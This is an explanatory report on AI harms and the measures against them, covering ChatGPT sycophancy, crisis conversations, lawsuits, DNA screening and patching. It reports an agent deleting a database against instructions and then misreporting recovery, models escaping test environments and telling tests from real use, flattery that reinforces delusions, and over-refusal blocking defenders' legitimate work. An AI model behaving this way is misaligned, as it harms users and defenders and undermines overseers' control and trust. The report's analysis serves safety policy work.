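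The fault came from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest answer. But if user approval counts for 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores 7.2 and the honest one 6.8, so training will favour the flattering answer.

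Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran standard tests of ability and safety, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the staff felt the model was slightly off. But the users in the trial liked it, as we would expect of people being flattered, and OpenAI released it.

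OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation with finding the fault, whereas OpenAI mentions its own monitoring and its users. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

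The faulty model was in use for about five days. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. It did so before the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

The rollback didn't make GPT-4o safe, because the earlier version had problems too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, observers watched how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to delusional users. One noted that GPT-4o became increasingly sycophantic during a conversation, and another noted that it claimed to be conscious. GPT-5 did better, though it sometimes corrected a delusion and reinforced it in the same sentence.

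### Conversations during a mental health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people. Many of them were presumably ill or in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may get help from it, so these figures measure opportunities for harm rather than actual harm.

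Newer models generally respond better. OpenAI tested an October 2025 version of GPT-5 against the August version on three sets of difficult conversations. The mental health set and the suicide set each had more than 1,000 conversations.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Desired response, suicide and self-harm | GPT-5 (August 2025): 77% | GPT-5 (October 2025): 91% |
| Desired response, psychosis, mania and similar crises | GPT-5 (August 2025): 27% | GPT-5 (October 2025): 92% |
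| Desired response, emotional reliance on AI | GPT-5 (August 2025): 50% | GPT-5 (October 2025): 97% |
| Discouraged self-harm, *DelusionEval* | GPT-4o: 30% | GPT-5.4: 70% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a 9% failure rate on the suicide test doesn't mean that 9% of real conversations about suicide go wrong. An automated system scored the answers. Clinicians also compared answers to such conversations, and in a sample of 630 they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say.

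The last row of the table comes from *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper from outside OpenAI that also measured other developers' models. Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged self-harm in 47% of cases, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B in 18% at best. A newer model isn't always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 discouraged it in 28% of cases and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 52%. An answer that fails to discourage self-harm doesn't necessarily encourage it, but it misses a chance to help.

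Laboratory tests may also differ from real conversations, which can go on for weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations in which users had become delusional. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to outside help 56% of the time. When they wrote about violence, it encouraged or assisted them 17% of the time. Because the users were delusional, these figures probably don't describe typical users.

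*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused help up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help, but the average number of refusals after which they repeated the recommendation ranged from 0.01 for the least persistent chatbot to 9.94 for the most persistent. All five chatbots tested in two versions persisted less in the newer one. This isn't obviously a step backwards, because someone who has refused help nine times may stop talking to a chatbot that suggests it a tenth time. Still, a test of only the first reply would miss the difference.

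*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) followed simulated users through longer conversations. It reported rates of high-intensity harm of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. Both models asked about suicidal intent in their first reply to a simulated teenage girl. Later in the same scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a suicidal wish as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without telling her how to get help.

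In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a measure for risks that build up over several conversations. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many failures remain.

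Medical records give a rough estimate of how often AI harms patients with psychosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found documented cases in which talking to AI had worsened psychosis in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. These cases were most common among people in their first episode. Many followed the release of GPT-4o, but the study couldn't show that the model caused them. The true rate is probably higher, because a case is recorded only if a doctor asks about AI and writes down the answer. The researchers say their figure agrees with OpenAI's, but OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse.

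### The lawsuits and what has changed

Families now seek a remedy mainly through the courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, according to Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and give a harmful answer in the same conversation.

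*He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) describes seven more suits, filed in November 2025, that blame OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o too early. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, agreed in principle to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). A settlement compensates the family, but no court decides whether the company is liable, so that question stays open for later cases.

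By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a separate federal case is also going ahead.

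State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe. They also accuse it of using flattery to make users dependent and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A false safety claim may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death.

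OpenAI has changed ChatGPT without waiting for a verdict. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. By the end of October it had also expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. In February 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped prompt these changes, though OpenAI also faced bad publicity and had been working with clinicians on some of the problems they address.

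These changes may not have been enough. The Lebanese family's 15-year-old son died in April 2026, a year after the GPT-4o rollback and six months after the October improvements. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he wrote about suicide, the San Francisco Focal reports. If that is true, a much newer system failed in a situation that OpenAI had specifically trained its models to handle.

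### Agents that go beyond their task

An AI agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person acts on it. In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, who had told it not to make changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin recovered it, and Replit began separating the databases that its agents work on from live ones.

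Lemkin's instruction was a weak guardrail because it worked only if the agent followed it. An agent can't delete data that it has no permission to change, however badly it misunderstands the task. Backups make such a mistake much less severe, though they don't prevent it. Software engineers were restricting permissions and keeping backups long before generative AI, and both precautions work with any model, including a downloaded one.

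Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. If it has a 0.1% chance of making one at each step and the steps are independent, it has about a 10% chance over 100 steps and a 63% chance over 1,000. A new model can therefore make fewer mistakes per step and still cause more accidents, because people trust it with longer tasks.

Testing itself can cause harm, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its supervision of models during training and testing. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days after its monitors detected that one had unauthorized internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety standards.

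California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and the EU is making its own inquiries. The number is worrying, but we can't work out how often agents escape, or compare newer models with older ones, without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how much freedom it gave the agents in each.

### One faulty model under many products

Many companies build their products on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI tool with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the tools fail independently, about ten hospitals will have a fault each year, and they can turn to the others for help. If all the tools share one base model and the fault is in that model, nothing will go wrong in most years, but about once in a century all 1,000 hospitals will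 have the fault at once.

The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people because they all used one default model, but OpenAI could also repair that model for everyone within a day. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model depends on each company that builds on it. The company has to hear about the fault, download the new version, repeat any fine-tuning, test the result and update its product. A small company that has lost interest in an old app may do none of this.

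Downloading a model does protect against bad updates that arrive automatically. A company that runs its own copy chooses its own updates, so it would not have received a bad one overnight as ChatGPT's users did. Open weights are therefore a reasonable choice for careful organisations that test each version, but old faults are likely to last longer for everyone else. Tse and colleagues give no figure for how often faults spread this way.

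#### Losing guardrails by accident

A company can also weaken a model's guardrails while trying to improve the model. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer questions, each with a helpful answer. Because none of the examples shows the model refusing a request, the new training can partly undo the earlier refusal training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two models on an ordinary public set of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share that produced harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16% for a small Llama 2 model, and from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. But Tse and colleagues still list such accidental damage among the main risks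 of open models.

The problem also affects hosted models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI. But a host can test the altered model and put filters around it, whereas someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to remember to do both. Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the new training data helped but didn't fully restore the guardrails.

The EU's rules for developers don't solve this problem, because they don't cover a company that does only a little fine-tuning, and the original developer never sees the altered version.

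### The comparison with other industries

People who are less worried about accidents often reply that every new technology has them. Cars and aircraft became much safer as manufacturers tested them, investigators found out why they crashed, and courts made companies pay for defects. AI companies could improve in the same way, and to some extent they have. OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update within days and changed its tests, and its newer models handle mental health crises much better than GPT-4o did.

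But AI companies can't rely on testing as much as car manufacturers can. A car doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good results may be misleading. Developers also replace models every few months, sometimes before anyone has studied the old ones properly.

Companies can best correct a fault when people notice it. Millions of users could see that GPT-4o had started flattering them. But a patient who gets a plausible wrong answer about a drug may never find out, and the company may not either.

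Liability gives large companies a reason to be careful, because they have money to lose and can't easily disappear. It gives much less reason to a volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model under a false name. Its effect on large companies will also remain uncertain until courts decide whether chatbots count as products and what evidence is enough to show that one caused a death.

#### What incident databases can show

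Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm, largely from news reports. These accounts are good evidence that a particular kind of accident happens, and developers can turn them into tests. If sycophancy had been prominent in such a collection before April 2025, someone at OpenAI might have thought to test for it.

We can't tell from these databases whether AI is becoming safer. If reports double while use quadruples, reported accidents per use have halved. But, as with the register of AI cyberattacks, reports can also double because journalists are looking harder. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take off. Outsiders rarely know how often people use a particular model for medical advice, and companies that know don't have to publish it. Mandatory incident reporting would produce a fuller count of accidents,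 but we could calculate a rate only if companies also reported use.

News reports also favour dramatic cases, so a lawsuit over a death gets attention, while a thousand people who each take the wrong dose for a week probably don't. A report that someone used a chatbot before coming to harm doesn't show what would have happened without it. For psychosis, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* recommends studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Such studies could also cover patients who use chatbots without getting worse, whom an incident database leaves out.

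## Which further measures could close the gap?

Better guardrails on hosted models and stricter duties on developers do little about someone who downloads a capable model and runs it privately. We therefore need to know which route to harm each further measure blocks, and whether it still works against an attacker who uses an open-weight model. We also need evidence that it works, and an idea of what it costs and who has to agree to it.

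### Access for checked users

A company that hosts a model can reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic does this by offering the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong guardrails on hacking and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations that work on security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

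OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for customers who review code, analyse malware or respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find software flaws and show that an attacker could exploit them. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small group of approved Red customers in November. Google runs a similar programme called Fairwind.

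OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from a test that used advanced security requests, such as asking a model to get past a login check.

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

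Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a point, so the model's own refusals must have blocked nearly all of these requests. Blue presumably helps more with everyday defensive work, which OpenAI admits its filters sometimes block.

These figures measure how much help approved customers get, not how many attackers get past the checks, which matters more for misuse. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors accounts, restricts what customers may do and has them sign legal statements. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that stops someone from logging in with only a stolen password. The device may not protect the access keys that customers' programs use, and attackers have repeatedly stolen those.

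A stolen account is also becoming more valuable. OpenAI rates the hacking ability of GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

#### Does strict blocking hamper defence?

Many security teams think that guardrails now get in their way. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when guardrails designed for the general public block legitimate work. His main example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to help with the forensic work, so the team lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face could switch because it hosts such models as its business, but most organisations would have found it much harder.

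Other defenders have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that Fable rejected tasks as harmless as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request for secure code could make Fable switch the user to a weaker model. These complaints came in the first days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic expected harmless requests to trigger fewer switches over time.

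About 100 security leaders objected more broadly in June, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of a tool while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

These are good arguments for giving vetted users access instead of blocking everyone equally. But a team has to get approval before an emergency, because if it applies during a break-in, it may still be waiting when it needs the model. Bianco advises organisations to track how often their model refuses and to have a fallback ready.

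Checked access also favours large organisations. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that big vendors get a head start, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software they depend on lack corporate security budgets. OpenAI accepts individuals, which helps if maintainers have time to apply and to use the model. Customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, which led Forrester to describe safety monitoring and possible government visibility as "adjacent concepts".

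Checked access does not restrict someone with an open-weight model. In British tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro hacked about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only months earlier. Checked access therefore delays misuse, and most of its value against hacking depends on which vulnerabilities defenders fix in the meantime.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

Repairing a flaw blocks every attacker who would have used it, whichever model they have. It also requires no new law.

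AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Mythos helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser, Claw Times reports. Later in the year, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown ones, and Mozilla classed them all as high severity. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166. Someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use such exploits to take complete control of it.

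The Firefox results suggest that one thorough search isn't enough. Mythos found hundreds of flaws in code that developers and security researchers had inspected for years, and a newer model still found dozens of serious ones. Defenders and attackers will probably both have to search again each time models improve.

Somebody also has to write and check the repairs. Mozilla has paid staff and began adding fixes soon after it received OpenAI's reports, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not be able to cope with a hundred reports. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes OpenAI's attempts to help, including a tool that both finds flaws and writes patches, and Patch the Planet, a scheme in which security firms and researchers work with the maintainers of open-source software.

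#### The delay before installation

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and publishing it can help attackers work out what flaw it fixes. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Suppose that 100 million machines need a patch and that half of those still without it install it each week. After four weeks, more than 6 million would still be vulnerable.

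Owners could install patches faster, but they would then have less time to test them. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is good evidence that hurried patching can cause outages, but it covers only the agency's. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked.

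A common compromise is to install a patch on a small share of machines, watch them for a day or two, and keep a way to undo it. This doesn't help hospitals and factories with equipment they can't easily update. Patches also don't stop attackers who log in with stolen passwords, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mostly did.

AI has helped remove hundreds of flaws, but we don't know how many attacks this has prevented. Reported attacks using AI rose sharply in 2026 even as repairs accelerated, though they might have risen more without the repairs.

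### Screening DNA orders

Scientists usually order long pieces of DNA from companies that make them to a requested sequence. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist can examine the order. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

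Screening DNA orders is useful because it comes between a design on a computer and a physical sample. It works equally well whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. But it covers only projects that need ordered DNA, and it does nothing about chemical weapons.

#### The 2025 test

Screening software can recognise only what its makers have prepared it for. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this limit in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Eric Horvitz, who led the project, says in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that the team asked whether AI design tools could alter toxic proteins so that they kept their structure, and potentially their function, but escaped detection. The screening tools missed thousands of the altered versions.

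The team then worked with the makers of the screening software to improve it. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how well the resulting proteins would work, so the remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success.

The test helped defenders find and reduce the weakness before anyone was known to have used it. But better design tools could create a similar problem. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said a significant future challenge is predicting dangerous proteins that don't exist yet, since current software looks for known ones.

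#### Who has to screen?

In the United States, companies that sell synthetic DNA didn't have to screen orders as of January 2026, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group ARI. The briefing quotes Emily Leproust, head of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, as saying that the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not.

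Those exceptions can make screening much less effective. Suppose that companies handling 90% of orders screen them, and that their software catches 97% of dangerous ones. Screening would catch about 87% of attackers' orders if they chose a company at random, but none if they all chose companies that don't screen. Extending screening to every company would then catch far more dangerous orders than raising the detection rate from 97% to 99%.

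A 2024 federal framework encouraged screening of gene synthesis orders mainly through research funding, so it left out work without federal money. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to add enforcement and develop a strategy for work without federal funding. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would make screening compulsory. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* explains that companies would have to screen orders and customers and undergo random tests, and could lose their certification if they failed to comply. By July, Congress had introduced the bill but not passed it.

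The proposal looks practical. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist and two other large suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, among the bill's supporters. Many leading American firms already follow the standards it would set, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). Such firms have a commercial reason to support the bill, because it would make their competitors pay for screening too.

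Screening also has to work across borders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that the United States could require screening by any company that sells to American customers, so foreign companies would adopt it without a treaty. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* welcomes a Californian proposal but warns that customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules.

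Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, so no company sees an order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that a 2023 US executive order only encouraged makers of this equipment to screen their customers. The proposed federal law would also cover these manufacturers.

### Checks on payments and identity

Fraud also involves a step outside the model, because the criminal usually has to get a payment into an account. Banks in Britain and the euro area compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The check can expose a criminal who pretends to be a known supplier, whether a person, a hosted model or a downloaded one wrote the invoice. It helps less in a romance scam, where the victim knows the name on the account and trusts the person behind it.

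Banks can also delay a suspicious payment and talk to the customer. British rules allow them up to 72 hours longer for this when they suspect fraud. Delays may also hold up honest customers' house purchases and wages, so it makes sense to delay only unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new account.

Identity checks make it harder for criminals to open the accounts they need. But checking only when an account is opened isn't enough, because criminals can capture the results of a genuine check, as they did in one of Anthropic's cases. Repeating the check before a risky payment would help, as would tying the account to a device the customer already uses.

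Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a financial reason to prevent fraud. If a bank repays £10 million a year, spending £2 million on checks that prevent a quarter of those losses saves it money. Without the duty to repay, the bank would bear the cost of the checks while its customers got most of the benefit.

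These controls existed before generative AI became common in fraud. Banks rarely know whether a criminal used AI, so it is hard to measure how well the controls work against AI fraud.

### Incentives for AI companies

Liability can give AI companies a similar reason to prevent harm. The American lawsuits against OpenAI are testing how far it extends to chatbots. The families suing in San Francisco want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does with software. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so its effects are not yet known.

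OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued, which is the best sign that liability works. Liability should work best for accidental harm to people who can identify the company responsible. It is less useful against misuse, because a developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. It is weaker still for open-weight models, and the European directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for that exemption.

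Liability could also make the security teams' problem worse. A company may have to pay if its model helps an attacker, but probably not if the model refuses to help a hospital during a break-in, so the company's safest choice is to block too much.

#### Insurance

Companies can replace the uncertain cost of future lawsuits with a yearly insurance premium. Insurers can charge less to a company that restricts its AI agents' permissions and keeps backups, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. Many firms already buy insurance against cyberattacks on these terms.

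AI is hard to insure because many customers can suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It would pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, most years will be close to that. But if all the companies depend on one model, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in a single year. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

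Private insurance is most promising for ordinary business mistakes. It is unlikely to cover a catastrophe unless a government shares the cost, and nobody insures an anonymous person who publishes an altered model.

#### Incident reporting

Laws in the EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents. These laws have produced some information, but not reliably, since OpenAI apparently failed to file one of its reports.

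It would be useful to extend incident reporting to near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes a test environment but does no damage. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous events to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, usually without a penalty for honest mistakes. AI companies will be reluctant to report near misses if each report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators could keep these reports confidential and still publish the lessons, though outsiders would then find it harder to hold a particular company to account.

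Developers also don't see what happens on other people's machines. To learn about misuse of open-weight models, governments would need reports from victims, hosting companies and security firms, including the name of the model when investigators can identify it. Those reports would at least help them estimate how much of the harm comes from downloaded models.

#### Independent testing

Independent testing has a better record than the other incentives. Government testers have found weaknesses, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its classifiers. FAR.AI's comparison showed very large differences between companies' guardrails. Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. With an open-weight model, the testers need to finish before the developer publishes the weights.

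Most of this testing is voluntary, but California has begun to regulate it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. One sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people can't audit compliance with state law.

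As Xinhua describes them, these laws cover who may check companies but not how often companies need checking. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared separate rules for California. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, regulators will also have to watch for auditors who win business by being lenient.

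### What experts expected in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of large models could take. Eight measures stood out when the experts judged how well each would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias.

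| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, lowest and highest across the four harms |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Audits by outsiders before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of a company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board committee | 59–79% |
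| Limits that halt development or release when a model crosses them | 51–78% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The experts thought that outside scrutiny mattered most, and at least 91% of them judged each of the 27 measures technically possible.

But the survey measured opinion, and Uuk and colleagues note that the ratings assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. A measure that would work very well under those conditions can achieve little when a company omits a report or a regulator has few staff. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, where they might have seen more of the practical problems.

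Later evidence supports some of the ratings better than others. Outside testing has repeatedly found weaknesses, as the experts expected. Filtering varies so much between companies that there is no general answer to whether it works.

The feasibility ratings look too optimistic for unlearning, one of the 27 measures. The leading methods may be feasible to apply, but a little further training can undo them in open models.

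The survey also covered only what AI developers could do, so it left out DNA screening, bank checks and most software repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more weight to such protections outside the model, on the grounds that some guardrails will probably fail. The survey included identity checks on users of the riskiest models, but they were not among its top eight measures. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now rely on these checks for their least restricted models.

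### How the measures compare

This section ranks measures by the strength of their evidence, then by feasibility where the evidence is similar. Most of the evidence concerns flaws repaired, orders caught or weaknesses found. It is much harder to show how many people escaped harm as a result. Here, "two years from now" means the end of 2028.

All the measures outside the model depend on another person or company acting, for example by selling DNA, transferring money or updating a server, so they can't stop a harm that someone carries out alone on their own computer. Incentives for companies also do little if nobody notices the harm or can trace it to a developer.

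| Measure, strongest first | Harm it reduces | Works against open-weight models? | Evidence so far | Feasible by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software with AI | Hacking | Yes | Strong that it removes flaws, but its effect on attacks is unknown | Yes for major software, doubtful for old equipment |
| Independent testing | Misuse and accidents | Mainly before release | Strong that it finds weaknesses, and some companies fix them | Yes if developers cooperate, but compulsory audits may take longer |
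| Screening DNA orders | Biological weapons | Yes | Moderate: software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a test | Yes at leading companies, but full coverage needs new laws |
| Access for checked users | Hacking and biological misuse | No | Moderate: defenders get much more help, but leakage to attackers is unknown | Already in use |
| Payment and identity checks | Fraud | Yes | Limited for fraud that involves AI | Already in use, with room to expand |
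| Incident reporting | Repeated accidents and misuse | Partly, if victims and hosts report too | Weak: companies have reported some incidents and missed others | Yes for serious incidents, harder for near misses |
| Liability | Accidents at identifiable companies | Rarely | Weak: OpenAI made changes after lawsuits, but also under public pressure | Partly, because courts are slow |
| Insurance | Ordinary business accidents | Rarely | Very weak | Yes for small losses, doubtful for catastrophes |
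| None of these | Sexual images that people make and keep privately, wrong answers that nobody notices, emotional dependence on a downloaded chatbot, and chemical weapons planned with a downloaded model | – | – | – |
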